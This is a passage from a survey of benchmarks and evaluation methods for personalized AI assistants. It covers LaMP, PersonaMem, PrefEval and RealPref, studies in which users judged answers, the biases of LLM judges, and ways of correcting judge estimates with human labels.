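The benchmarks in the previous section test whether a model can recognize the better of two answers. An assistant has to write its own answer, often after many conversations with the same user. These answers are harder to grade because every model writes a different one and the user is rarely there to judge them. Benchmark designers therefore compare each answer with something the user once wrote, a list of points it should cover, or one of the user's recorded preferences.

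### Imitating a person's past writing

The earliest of these tests checks whether a model can reproduce what a particular person wrote. *LaMP* (Salemi, Mysore and colleagues, 2023) builds seven tasks from real people's records. In three of them, the model predicts a choice, such as how many stars a shopper gave a product. In the other four, it writes a news headline, a research paper title, an email subject line, or a tweet. For a headline, the model receives an article and some of the journalist's earlier headlines, and tries to write the one the journalist used. *Preference Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) lists roughly 1,000 to 2,500 users and 12,000 to 25,000 items for each of six tasks.

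*LongLaMP* (Kumar, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to emails, research abstracts, product reviews and Reddit posts. Its main test has about 9,700 items. To write a review, the model receives the product description, the person's rating, a summary of their experience and some of their earlier reviews.

Both benchmarks grade writing by its word overlap with the person's own text, which is called the reference. The usual measure is ROUGE. In its simplest form, ROUGE-1, the score is

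2 × (shared words) / (words in the answer + words in the reference)

A variant, ROUGE-L, counts only shared words that appear in the same order.

Suppose Ana asks an assistant to decline a dinner invitation, and the reference is the reply she wrote herself: "Thanks for the invitation but I cannot come on Friday." One model mistakenly accepts, writing "Thanks for the invitation, I can come on Friday." Eight of its nine words match the ten-word reference, so its F1 score is 16/19, or 0.84, on both ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L. Another model correctly declines with "Sorry, I am busy that evening," but it shares only the word "I" with the reference and scores 2/16, or 0.13, on both metrics.

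A model can also score higher without learning anything about the person. When Salemi and colleagues trained a small model to write email subjects, it scored 0.379 without any earlier emails and 0.473 with a random email from anyone in the dataset. A random email by the same person raised the score only to 0.486, so most of the improvement over 0.379 came from seeing an example of the task. The person's most relevant earlier email raised it to 0.586, but this may largely reflect subject matter, since people often write several emails under the same subject line. The emails are private, and later studies such as *Reasoning Meets Personalization* (2025) leave this task out. The gains were smaller on the public writing tasks. For tweets, the best score was 0.528, compared with 0.509 without personal data.

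Different overlap measures can also disagree. When Kumar and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a person's earlier Reddit posts, its ROUGE-L score fell from 0.140 to 0.137, but its score on METEOR, which also gives credit for synonyms and different forms of a word, rose from 0.153 to 0.208. *Reasoning-Enhanced Self-Training for Long-Form Personalized Text Generation* (2025) used a language model to grade LongLaMP outputs instead, because word matching works poorly on long texts. *Less Is Personal* still uses ROUGE to grade the writing of Qwen3.5-9B, a 2026 model, on LaMP.

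People don't always want an assistant to write as they do, a more basic problem that a better measure of similarity would not fix. A researcher who tends to write vague titles may ask for help because they want a clear one.

### Meeting the need behind a question

LaMP-QA, the source of the questions in Ma and colleagues' Personalized RewardBench, replaces the reference text with the asker's own account of what they wanted to know. Salemi and Zamani's *LaMP-QA* covers more than 45 kinds of question. *Rubric-Aware On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes each rubric as a list of the key points in a longer explanation that the asker wrote along with the question. According to *Pathways of Thoughts* (2025), an evaluator then scores the answer 0, 1 or 2 on each point, depending on how well the answer addresses that point.

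This is better evidence of what the person needed than word overlap is, because the criteria come from that person and any wording can satisfy them. But this kind of rubric rewards coverage. Suppose the rubric for the bored doctoral student's question has five points, and two matter far more than the rest. A short answer that deals fully with those two and skips the others scores 4 out of 10. A long answer that touches on all five without resolving any scores 5. The student might well prefer the short answer, but it scores lower because the rubric doesn't weight the points or penalize length.

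### Following a preference stated earlier

*Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong et al., 2025) tests whether a model remembers and acts on what the user has told it. In one example, a user says they don't like jazz, talks about other things, and later asks what to do in New Orleans. A typical list of attractions would include jazz clubs, so the model has to use the earlier remark to answer well.

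PrefEval contains 1,000 pairs of a preference and a later question, which the researchers wrote with help from language models. Each preference appears in three forms: the user states it outright, reveals it by accepting or rejecting suggestions, or mentions it in passing in a longer conversation about something else. Up to 100,000 tokens (word fragments) of unrelated conversation come between the preference and the question. In one version of the test, the model writes an answer and an LLM judge makes four yes-or-no checks, such as whether the answer violates the preference and whether it is helpful. In the multiple-choice version, only one of four options respects the preference.

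With ten turns between the preference and a question about restaurants for a trip, OpenAI's o1-preview followed the preference 50% of the time. When the researchers added a sentence telling it to consider the user's earlier preferences, it did so 98% of the time. With 300 turns in between, the same sentence raised its score from 14% to 98%. The model could evidently find the preference, but often didn't do so without the reminder. These models date from 2024, but a similar reminder also improved GPT-5's answers in a 2026 benchmark described below.

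The reminder also indicates that an earlier preference is relevant to the question. In ordinary use, nobody supplies this information, and many requests are unrelated to anything the user has said before. Every PrefEval question is written so that the preference applies, so a model could get full marks by working every remembered preference into every answer, although users would soon find this tiresome.

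### Inferring preferences from conversations

People often reveal preferences without stating them, and their preferences change. *Know Me, Respond to Me* (Jiang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) introduces PersonaMem, a benchmark that tests whether models can infer these preferences and track how they change. GPT-4o wrote life histories for 20 invented users and expanded them into conversations with a chatbot, on subjects from therapy to home decoration. The longest conversation histories are about a million tokens. The benchmark has around 6,000 questions, and the model answers each by choosing one of four replies. The wrong replies rely on irrelevant or outdated facts.

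In one example, a user who loved Italian food has developed a gluten allergy and mentions a visit to an Italian restaurant. The correct reply asks about the allergy and guesses that the restaurant served gluten-free pizza. The best models at the time, including GPT-4.5, answered about 52% of questions correctly, compared with 25% for random guessing. Averaged over 15 models, accuracy was 72% on questions about why a preference had changed, but 43% on recommendations that had to fit the user's current preferences.

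Some of the errors may come from the answer key. When three people checked 90 of the items, they judged the designated reply best in 90% of cases, so even a perfect model might lose about ten points. Other items depend on a debatable inference. In one, a user likes a yoga class for its fixed weekly schedule and later has no time to cook. The reply marked correct suggests weekly deliveries of packed meals, but a real person could easily want routine in exercise and variety in food.

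*PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) increased the number of invented users to 1,000 and made most of the preferences implicit. For example, a user might ask for help polishing an email that happens to reveal what they like to eat, and later ask a question about food. The test has 5,000 questions, which models answer either by choosing among four options or by writing a response. Three copies of GPT-5-Chat judge whether each written response reflects the user's preference.

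GPT-5-Chat scored 45.6% on multiple choice and 46.2% on open answers. A much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, scored 55.2% and 60.7% after Jiang and colleagues trained it to keep a short written memory of each user. However, its 18,000 training questions came from the same process as the test questions, and GPT-5-Chat judged its open answers in both training and testing. The small model may have learned patterns specific to this dataset and judge along with a general skill.

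Across all the models tested, accuracy was 49% when a preference matched the stereotype for someone of the user's background, 42% when it was neutral, and 33% when it went against the stereotype. The models therefore seem to rely partly on stereotypes. They also confused the user with other people. Accuracy was only 17.5% when a preference in the conversation belonged to someone else, such as the writer of a message the user had pasted in.

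### Completing tasks for a user

Assistants increasingly act for people as well as answering them. PersonaLens, a 2025 benchmark, covers this use, and *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an interactive environment for task-oriented personalization. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) goes further by giving agents access to a user's simulated social media, messages, chatbot conversations and calendar.

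Its 200 users are composites based on real people's activity. Meta pooled the activity of about ten people with similar interests at a time and drew new users from each pool, so that nobody could be identified. The data contain more than a million actions, such as likes and skipped posts. GPT-5.5 then generated the other details of each user's life, including a name, a career, messages and conversations.

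In one type of task, the agent has to notice that a user is about to make a mistake. For example, the calendar might show a flight from JFK airport in New York while the user asks about a train to Newark, New Jersey. The agent should warn the user, but say nothing when there is no real problem. None of the eight systems tested scored above 12.5%. They did much better on tasks with a clear goal. GPT-5.5 scored 27.5% on summarizing a user's messages when it received the whole history in its prompt, and 65.2% when it could search the files. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best overall score, 53.7%.

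PersonaMem-v3 also includes a test based on recorded behaviour, so no judge has to guess what the user would like. The model ranks 16 posts, and its score depends on how high it places one that the user went on to engage with. Scores ranged from 25 to 35 out of 100, but they are hard to interpret because the users are composites of several people. If successive actions come from different people in the pool, even a perfect understanding of one person would not predict the next action.

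### Following preferences over long histories

Guo and colleagues' own benchmark, RealPref, tests how performance changes as conversation histories grow longer and preferences become less explicit. It has 100 invented users with 13 preferences each. Each user states or implies ten of them in conversation, and the model has to infer the other three from those ten. For example, someone who buys cruelty-free cosmetics might also want eco-friendly cleaning products. The histories range from about 2,000 to 247,000 tokens.

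In one item, a user finds gym workouts monotonous and prefers to dance at community events. She later asks how to stay active in her free time. The multiple-choice version offers dance events, gym classes, a daily workout programme at home, and a weightlifting schedule. Three options are structured routines, so a model can pick the dance events as the odd one out without any information about her.

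Models can often answer benchmark questions without the user's history. When Guo and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite the multiple-choice questions without any history, it got 56.3% right, compared with 25% for random guessing. A model that scored 78% with the history would be only about halfway between 56.3% and a perfect score. To reduce this problem, PersonaMem and PersonaMem-v2 drop questions that a model could answer without the history, but a stronger model might still answer some of the remaining questions from clues that the first one missed.

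RealPref also has a true-or-false version that shows one option at a time, so the model can't compare options. Without the history, Gemini scored 54.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. With the history, on a sample of 30% of the benchmark, GPT-5 mini scored 81.5% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 67.9%.

An LLM judge scores open answers from 1 to 5 on awareness of the user's preference, agreement with it, and general quality. In one experiment, Qwen3-235B received the question along with the most relevant passages from the user's history. Its awareness score was 4.5 when users had stated a preference directly and 3.7 when they had revealed it only through experiences described in several conversations. Longer histories also lowered the scores of the best models.

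The rubric rewards a style of personalization that other designers reject. An answer has to mention the user's preference to score more than 1 for awareness, so an assistant that simply recommends three good dance nights loses points even though the user gets what she wants. PersonaMem-v3 fails answers containing statements such as "I know you like X", which its designers consider intrusive. An assistant trained to do well on one of these benchmarks could do worse on the other, and neither team asked users which style they prefer.

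### Win rates

Many studies report how often a judge prefers one system's answers to another's, rather than giving each system an absolute score. These win rates are easy to collect and need no reference text or rubric. But they depend on the opposing system, so beating a weak system 70% of the time may be less impressive than beating a strong one 55% of the time. A system can also win every comparison and still give answers that would disappoint the user.

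Win rates also depend on how ties are counted. To check the quality of their data, Guo and colleagues had people compare RealPref's preferences and conversations with PrefEval's and pick the more plausible of each pair. RealPref won 69% of the comparisons, lost 13% and tied 18%. Its win rate is 69% if ties count as losses, 78% if each tie counts as half a win, and 84% if ties are left out. Guo and colleagues also point out that a newer language model wrote RealPref's conversations, which gave them an advantage. Similarly, when a study compares personalized answers with ordinary ones written by a different model, a high win rate may only show that one model writes better.

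The table compares the benchmarks. The accuracies come from different tasks, so they don't show which benchmark is hardest.

| Benchmark | Users | Size | How answers are scored | Accuracy of a strong model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMP | Real writers, viewers and shoppers | 12,000 to 25,000 items in each of six tasks | Word overlap for the writing tasks | No accuracy score for writing |
| LongLaMP | Real writers | About 9,700 test items | Word overlap | No accuracy score |
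| LaMP-QA | Real people who posted questions | 2,830 questions | Rubric from the asker's explanation | No accuracy score |
| PrefEval | Invented preferences | 1,000 preferences in three forms | Yes-or-no checks, multiple choice | 50%, or 98% with a reminder (o1-preview, one topic) |
| PersonaMem | 20 invented users | About 6,000 questions | Multiple choice | 52% (GPT-4.5) |
| PersonaMem-v2 | 1,000 invented users | 5,000 questions | Multiple choice, LLM judge | 60.7% on open answers (trained Qwen3-4B) |
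| PersonaMem-v3 | 200 composites of real users | Over a million recorded actions | LLM judge, fixed checks, ranking | 53.7% (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| RealPref | 100 invented users | 1,300 preferences | Multiple choice, true or false, rubric | 81.5% on true or false (GPT-5 mini) |

### What the tests leave out

None of the benchmarks in the table has users judge the answers written for them. Real people supplied the material for LaMP, LongLaMP and LaMP-QA, but most of the tests that involve conversations use invented users, which creates the problems of realism described earlier. Newer benchmarks, including PersonaMem-v3, are starting to change this. *SocialPersona* (2026) uses real people's social media data, including images, to test both the profiles and the replies that models write.

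Most of the tests also measure recall more than judgement. PrefEval and RealPref contain only questions to which a known preference applies, so they can't detect a model that applies preferences where it shouldn't. PersonaMem-v2 partly addresses this by including users who ask the chatbot to forget something, and PersonaMem-v3 has a group of tasks in which the model should refrain from personalizing.

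These benchmarks largely leave out new users. LaMP and LongLaMP both have a test whose users don't appear in the training data, and LongLaMP compares its version to a cold start. But these users still have a long record, averaging from 34 earlier texts for reviews to 120 for abstracts in LongLaMP. The test shows whether a method works for people it wasn't trained on, but not what an assistant should do in someone's first conversation. One task in PersonaMem-v3 comes closer, by asking for something that depends on a personal fact the user has never shared. With the full history in the prompt, GPT-5.5 avoided inventing the fact 89% of the time, and Gemini 3.5 Flash 47%.

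More benchmarks now test how models handle changed preferences. All three versions of PersonaMem do so, as does PERMA (2026), which has ten user profiles and 2,166 preference details according to *Learning What to Share and What to Personalize* (2026). The results suggest that storing more facts is not enough. In PersonaMem-v3, GPT-5.5 scored 79.7% on expired preferences when it used notes it had written and revised itself. With Mem0, a commercial system that stores separate facts and retrieves those most similar to the question, it scored 56.9% and used the outdated preference about half the time.

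The preference changes in PersonaMem are partly artificial. In the first two versions, a language model wrote them, usually with a clear reason such as an allergy. In the third, they come from real activity, but each user is a composite of different people, so an apparent change could simply be a switch from one person's actions to another's.

These benchmarks cover languages other than English poorly. RealPref is mainly in English, and the LaMP benchmarks draw on sources such as the Huffington Post, Amazon reviews and Reddit. PersonaMem-v2 includes conversations in several languages, and PERMA's profiles span ten countries. However, a profile of someone from another country doesn't test whether an assistant can recognize a preference expressed in that person's language, where politeness may make a dislike much harder to detect.

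## Do automated judges agree with the users themselves?

Many of the benchmarks above use an LLM judge to evaluate answers. In personalization studies, the judge usually also receives a description of the user. In *EpiPersona* (2026), for example, the judge is given a conversation, two candidate answers and the user's preference profile, and must choose the answer that user is more likely to prefer. It writes a brief explanation and then replies "First" or "Second".

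Automated judges, like simulated users, are always available, while the real user rarely is and may not exist. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 papers on personalization from ACL 2025, a major language processing conference. Seventeen used LLM judges, and only ten of those checked whether the judges were reliable. Two of the 31 ran studies with real users.

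### An early test against users' own choices

Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, compared LLM judges' choices with what real people had chosen or written. They gave each model a persona, with details such as age, education and religion, and two responses to choose between. GPT-4 picked the right one 73% of the time on PRISM, 63% on the opinion polls in OpinionQA, and 59% on reactions to distressing news articles. It scored 95% on a set of Reddit posts, but one response in each pair openly displayed a trait from the persona, so the task tested reading comprehension more than prediction.

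Dong and colleagues blame the low scores mainly on "persona sparsity", meaning that the persona often lacks the facts needed to predict the user's preference. Knowing that someone is a doctor, for example, doesn't reveal what they like to drink. They therefore asked each judge to rate its certainty from 1 to 100, and counted ratings of 80 or more as high. GPT-4's high-certainty judgements were right about 90% of the time on PRISM and 80% on OpinionQA. But these judgements covered only 120 of 991 pairs on PRISM and 480 of 3,015 on OpinionQA, so keeping only them would discard most of the test.

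Another experiment shows that the PRISM result had little to do with personalization. When GPT-4 received only the participant's religion instead of the full persona, its overall accuracy was still 73%, and it was still highly certain about 92 pairs. Dong and colleagues explain that one answer was often clearly better, whoever was asking. On OpinionQA, where neither answer is better in general, removing the other details lowered accuracy from 63% to 59% and left only ten high-certainty judgements.

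They also asked crowdworkers who didn't know the users to read the personas and judge 300 OpinionQA questions. The majority vote of three crowdworkers was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 62.3% for GPT-4. A better judge might not help much if the persona doesn't contain the answer.

This result also weakens a common way of validating judges. *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026) calls its judge a reliable proxy for human preferences because it agreed with the majority vote of graduate students 90% of the time. The nine students who took part were given a profile and picked the answer that seemed more personalized and useful. They and the judge may simply have drawn the same conclusions from the same profile, and the person it described never checked those conclusions.

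### Real conversations judged by strangers

*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) divides personalization into three stages and compares models with people at each. A system first extracts lasting facts about the user ("attributes") from past conversations, then decides which matter for a new prompt, and finally writes an answer that uses them. The data include 550 real conversations by 50 users, taken from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs.

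In the first stage, Llama 3.3 70B extracted attributes from these conversations and from three synthetic datasets, and three annotators checked them. They judged an additional 22% of the attributes from real conversations faulty or doubtful. Across all the datasets, over half of the problems were overgeneralizations, such as inferring from one translation request that a user is learning French. Another 16% were details of a task recorded as facts about the user, such as five years of marketing experience taken from a fictional cover letter.

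Many of these errors were easy to repair. Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier on the annotators' labels to flag unsupported attributes, then had the extraction model revise them. On 250 attributes, this raised the share that people accepted from 58% to over 90%.

In the second stage, three annotators and five models decided whether each attribute should influence the answer to a prompt. The annotators marked about 20% as relevant and the models 40% to 60%. The models agreed with one another more than the people did (average Cohen's kappa of 0.60 versus 0.43), but kappa between models and people was only 0.30. As with simulated users, agreement among several model judges is therefore weak evidence that they agree with people.

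The wording of the task may have contributed to this gap. The instructions defined an attribute as relevant if it would change the response "in ANY way", including its tone or examples. A model that applies this definition literally will mark many attributes as relevant. One untrained model marked "the user is creative" as relevant to a question about musical scales because a creative person might like more examples. After training on the annotators' majority votes, it marked the attribute as irrelevant because the definition of a scale should stay the same. The share of its selections that people also considered relevant rose from 27% to 61%.

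In the third stage, each of the five models wrote answers using only attributes that people had marked as relevant. The annotators compared these with generic answers on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant no preference. They rated 54.6% of the personalized answers equal to or worse than the generic ones. Their average rating was 3.18, which slightly favors personalization, and the LLM judges gave the personalized answers higher ratings than the annotators did.

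| Judge | Average rating | Correlation with people's average rating |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.18 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.02 | 0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.43 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.52 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 3.49 | 0.18 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.41 | 0.11 |

Llama's ratings correlated most strongly with people's, but they were also the most inflated and greatly overstated how much personalization improved the answers.

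The best judges' correlation of 0.38 should be compared with the annotators' correlation with one another, which was only 0.33. By a rough calculation, a fourth annotator who agreed with the others to that extent would correlate at about 0.44 with the average of the three, so the best judges were not much worse than another annotator would be. The three annotators were crowdworkers rating answers on behalf of WildChat users they had never met, and those users had not written the prompts. Zhang and colleagues agree that the user should ideally be the judge.

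### Users judging answers about themselves

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, whose repeat test appeared earlier, asked the users themselves. Its 87 participants had ChatGPT summarize what it knew about them, checked the summary, and added recent events from their lives. One of three models then answered each of their own past queries twice, once with nine retrieved memories in its prompt and once without. Participants chose the answer they would rather receive, without being told which one used the memories. Each participant judged 15 pairs and was paid $14 an hour for about half an hour's work, including time spent on the profile, so a judgement cost about 47 cents.

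The instructions for using memories had three versions. The conservative version let the model use a memory only if it would meaningfully improve the answer, the ordinary version told it to use memories where relevant, and the aggressive version told it to look for connections to the user's life and mention them explicitly.

| Condition | Preferred answer without memories | Preferred answer with memories | About the same |
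|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 40.6% | 43.3% | 16.1% |
| Ordinary | 41.9% | 38.7% | 19.4% |
| Aggressive | 49.3% | 34.6% | 16.2% |
| Ordinary, GPT-5.2 | 34.9% | 44.1% | 21.1% |
| Ordinary, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.5% | 30.7% | 9.8% |
| Ordinary, Claude Opus 5 | 36.5% | 48.1% | 15.4% |

Users liked the answers with memories less as the instructions became more insistent. The choice of model mattered even more, since memories helped GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 5 but hurt Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures cover only the 15 pairs per person in which memory changed the answer most, which the researchers selected using a language model. In ordinary use, more of the pairs would probably be ties.

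Two examples show how giving a model memories of the user can help or hurt. One user asked whether to watch "them" in one sitting. Without memories, the model replied with a question about what "them" meant. With memories, it used a note about the Spider-Man trilogy to infer that the user meant three films. The user slightly preferred the second answer. Another user had a presentation due the next day and asked when to work on it. The answer with memories suggested noon because the profile listed that as the user's most productive time. The user much preferred the generic schedule given without memories, but didn't explain why.

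The researchers then tested automated judges on the 291 pairs for which a user had called one answer "much better". GPT-5.2 was given the query, the memories and both answers, and it correctly predicted the user's choice 58.1% of the time. Adding a rubric about appropriate memory use raised this to 59.6%. Always choosing the answer without memories would have been right 55.0% of the time. The judge chose the answer with memories on 67% of pairs, while users chose it on 45%. Swapping the order of the two answers changed the judge's choice on 22% of pairs.

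An even simpler rule, based only on which model wrote the pair, would have beaten the judge. The rule picks the answer with memories for GPT-5.2 and Claude, and the one without for Gemini. The published figures imply that it would be right on 187 of the 291 pairs, or 64%. The rule is chosen with hindsight, but it shows how little the judge gained from reading the answers and the memories.

Balepur and colleagues found a similar gap with MyScholarQA, a system that infers a profile from papers a researcher has chosen, suggests ways to tailor a report and then writes it. Given a profile, LLM judges preferred the personalized suggestions to generic ones 91% to 95% of the time. But in a pilot study, five real users liked both kinds about equally.

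The team then interviewed 21 computer scientists for 90 minutes each. The scientists were satisfied with 73% of what the system produced, but their complaints revealed nine common problems that the automated metrics had missed. For example, some suggestions were so specific that they would have narrowed the report too much, and some profiles applied a habit from one paper to all of a person's work. Four LLM judges tried to predict these reactions from definitions of each problem and six examples. The test contained two liked items for every disliked one, so always guessing "liked" would be right 67% of the time, and no judge did significantly better. The test was hard because the team had picked half of the liked items to resemble the disliked ones.

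### A reward model trained on users' judgements

The reward model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* predicted 72.8% of the same 291 choices. It still uses a language model to assess the answers, but learns from users how much each quality matters:

1. A language model reads batches of ten training pairs, with the users' choices, and proposes qualities that might explain them.
2. It merges duplicates from five such rounds, leaving 12 features in the example that the paper describes. Three concern memory, such as whether an answer assumes more about the user than the query supports. The others include length and the number of headings.
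3. For each pair, the system measures the features. Most of them compare the two answers, with a program counting headings and length and a language model scoring qualities that need judgement.
4. Logistic regression gives each feature a weight and adds up the results to predict the choice.

The largest weights were on headings (0.65) and length (0.57), followed by the relevance of the memories (0.39) and whether the evidence justified the answer's personal assumptions (0.32). Unwarranted assumptions had a weight of −0.20. If the model predicted a 50% chance that the user would prefer the answer with memories, one standard deviation more headings in that answer would raise the chance to 66%. If the answer also had one standard deviation more unwarranted assumptions, the chance would be 61%.

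Headings and length have nothing to do with the user, and accuracy was 67.0% with only the nine features that don't concern memory, compared with 62.5% with only the three that do. The weights are also the same for everyone, so the model learns how people in general want an assistant to use memories. It would treat a user who enjoys personal touches the same as one who finds them creepy.

The researchers always tested the model on people whose choices were not in its training data, which makes the test fairer. But they used only 291 pairs, so the 72.8% accuracy has a margin of error of about five percentage points, or more if one person's choices resemble each other. Only 45 pairs came from Claude, so the 82% accuracy on those has a margin of about 11 points. The test also leaves out ties and slight preferences, which made up nearly two-thirds of the 821 usable judgements and are harder to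 predict. Even on the clear cases, inconsistent answers keep the highest achievable score below 100%.

The trained model's confidence was a useful guide to its accuracy. On the quarter of pairs where it was most confident, it was right 88.8% of the time. By contrast, GPT-5.2's stated confidence averaged 76.6 out of 100 when it was right and 73.8 when it was wrong. This casts doubt on Dong and colleagues' proposal to filter judgments by the judge's stated certainty, at least without checking that certainty on the task at hand.

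### Why judges reward visible personalization

An automated judge can check whether an answer mentions the user's interests, but not whether the user would welcome the mention. *APM* (Spohn, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that judges respond to the appearance of personalization. It instructed a Qwen model to write as if it knew the user well, but gave it no information about any user. A judge that also had no information about the user rated how personalized the answers were on a ten-point scale. The average rating was 1.90 for ordinary answers and 8.89 for those written as if the model knew the user, even though the judge's average rating of general quality fell from 8.06 to 6.46.

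Giving the judge a profile reduced this error but did not remove it. The pretence still raised the score from 4.87 to 5.48 when the profile was a list of user attributes, and from 0.81 to 1.78 when it was a written persona. The judge's personalization scores also reflected general quality. A much smaller Qwen model scored 16% to 30% lower on personalization than the larger one, although neither had any information about the user.

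Zhang and colleagues looked for the same effect by comparing ratings of answers that explicitly mentioned an attribute with ratings of answers that didn't. Several open-weight judges rated the answers with explicit mentions higher. The human annotators rated the two kinds almost the same, with a gap of 0.03 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overcorrected, rating the answers with explicit mentions 0.39 points lower.

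The models that mentioned attributes most often in their own answers also rewarded such mentions most when judging, with a rank correlation of 0.90. This suggests that models favor answers that resemble their own, which would be a particular problem when a developer uses the same model to write and grade answers. But there were only five models, and answers with explicit mentions may have differed in other ways.

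Including memories in a judge's prompt can be enough to produce the bias. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a Skywork reward model judged the same pairs of answers with and without the memories in its input. It chose the answer with memories in 81% of pairs when its input included them and in 20% when it didn't. Adding the memories also lowered its accuracy from 59% to 53%.

Spohn and colleagues avoid the bias by asking narrower questions and balancing the scoring. Their judge rates a single quality, such as how persuasive an answer is, and their simulated users are equally likely to want more or less of it. Suppose the judge gives every answer 8 out of 10 for persuasiveness. This counts as 8 for users who want more persuasion and 11 − 8 = 3 for users who want less, so the average is 5.5, whether the judge tends to score high or low. A system can beat 5.5 only by working out which users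 want more persuasion and which want less. The model that pretended to know the user scored 5.42 on this measure.

The balancing works because the researchers assign preferences at random, which they can't do with real people. But any developer can repeat the pretence test. If a judge gives high marks to a model that has only been told to sound familiar, that judge's scores for a real personalized system mean little.

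### How people test models for themselves

Many users already run their own evaluations. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 volunteers, nearly all of them technical, about "vibe-testing", or trying a model on one's own prompts to see how it does. Of the volunteers, 82% had done this, and 86% had come across a model that felt very different from its benchmark scores. The most common methods were trying tasks from their own work and comparing answers side by side. When judging answers, 92% looked for correctness, 59% for clarity and 41% for fit with their way of working.

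The team also studied 40 public comparisons from blogs, forums and videos, and concluded that people personalize both the questions they ask and the standards they apply. Most personalization benchmarks vary only the standards. To test whether the questions matter, Itzhak and colleagues rewrote coding problems to suit four invented users and had LLM judges compare the solutions from each user's point of view. For a beginner, GPT-5.1 beat the smaller GPT-OSS-20B on 3% of the original problems and 77% of the personalized ones. With neutral rewording, the figure was 6%, so the change came from the personal details, not the rephrasing.

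It is unknown whether real beginners would agree with the LLM judges. Six graduate students, also judging on behalf of the invented users, agreed with the judges 89% of the time on the original problems. On the personalized problems, agreement was low across a sample of only eight comparisons. The judges are therefore least trustworthy on the personalized problems, which produced the main result. A simpler use of the idea would be to let people bring their own prompts and choose between the answers themselves, which would also produce preference labels.

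### When a judge is good enough

A judge is most reliable when the user's profile is enough to decide the question. It can usually detect when a restaurant suggestion for a vegetarian contains meat, and Dong and colleagues' 95% on Reddit posts reflects this kind of task. It is much less reliable at predicting whether a user would like an answer, especially when one answer uses more personal information than the other.

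Some researchers accept a weak judge on the grounds that they only need to compare systems. *Puda* (2026), a study of how much personal data an assistant needs, found correlations of 0.45 to 0.53 between its judge and the average ratings of eight people. It kept the judge because the judge's scores followed the same trends across conditions as the ratings did. This is reasonable if the judge's bias affects all the systems equally. But in a study that varies the amount of personal data, a judge that rewards visible personal details will favour the conditions with more data, whether or not users prefer them.

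*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) recommends accepting that judges are biased and correcting their results with a small set of human labels. For personalization, those labels should come from the users themselves. Suppose a judge prefers the personalized answer in 65% of 2,000 pairs, and users label another 100 pairs. On those 100, the judge prefers the personalized answer 67 times and the users prefer it 45 times. The judge overstates the rate by 22 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 65 − 22 = 43%.

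*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that this estimate is unbiased and gives its variance, which can be written as

p(1 − p)/n + [e − (p − t)²]/m

Here n is the number of pairs that only the judge labels, and m is the number that users label as well. The judge prefers the personalized answer at rate p, the users' true rate is t, and e is the share of pairs on which the judge and users disagree. The first term is small because judge labels are cheap. The second term depends on how often the judge is wrong.

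The judge in the memory study disagreed with users on about 42% of pairs. With a judge like that, the standard error in this example is about six percentage points, compared with five for the 100 user labels alone, so adding the judge makes the estimate worse. The researchers could give the judge's labels less weight, but even the best weighting would reduce the number of user labels needed by less than 5%. An unbiased judge that agreed with users 85% of the time would cut the error to four points, making 100 user labels as precise as about 150 without the judge. When users are almost evenly split, an unbiased judge has to agree with them on more than about 75% of pairs before this correction reduces the number of user labels needed.

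The user labels should come from the same kinds of prompts and answers as the rest of the test, and include both slight and strong preferences. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) also recommends deciding how many labels to collect for each of the judge's possible verdicts, since the judge may be wrong more often when it picks the personalized answer. Each system needs its own correction if the systems differ in how openly they use personal facts. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that corrected estimates can become unstable with few labels, and that diagnostics can reveal a poor judge but not fix it.

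These corrections apply to averages. They don't identify which verdicts were wrong, so they can't turn a biased judge into a good source of training labels. They also can't be estimated precisely for one user. With ten labels, the standard error would be about 12 points even for the 85% judge.

To predict an individual's judgements, a developer can instead put some of that user's past judgements in the judge's prompt. He and colleagues did this with up to eight examples. Adding users' spoken reasons for their judgements helped most. Records of how users moved through the task on screen were easier to collect but often made predictions worse. The judge had most trouble with people who often declared a tie or whose choices differed from the consensus. People who differ from the consensus have the most to gain from personalization, so an average over all users could make a judge look adequate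 even if it predicts their choices poorly.

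## Frameworks that also measure fairness, safety and over-personalization

Most of the scores in the earlier sections are averages over users, which can hide poor results for a minority of them. These scores also don't measure whether a model has become less safe or more likely to agree with users' mistakes.

### Four measures of a dataset

In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong and colleagues begin with the dataset, because the most that any method can gain depends on the people in it. They use four measures:

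- **Disagreement between users** is the share of pairs on which at least one user differs from the others. A stricter version counts pairs on which at least 30% of users differ from the majority.
- **Consistency within a user** is how stable one person's choices are over time and across similar situations.
- **Minority users** are those whose choices match the majority's less than half the time.
- **Room for personalization** is the gap between the accuracy of a single shared model and the ceiling set by people's consistency.

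They applied these to the Reddit summaries and to two synthetic datasets. *Personalized Soups* uses opposed one-line preferences, and PersonalLLM uses eight reward models, each simulating one user. Users disagreed on every pair in *Personalized Soups*, 87% of pairs in PersonalLLM and 49% in the Reddit data. By the stricter measure, they disagreed on 98%, 16% and 27% of pairs, respectively. Only PersonalLLM had a minority user, whose preferences matched the majority's 33% of the time.

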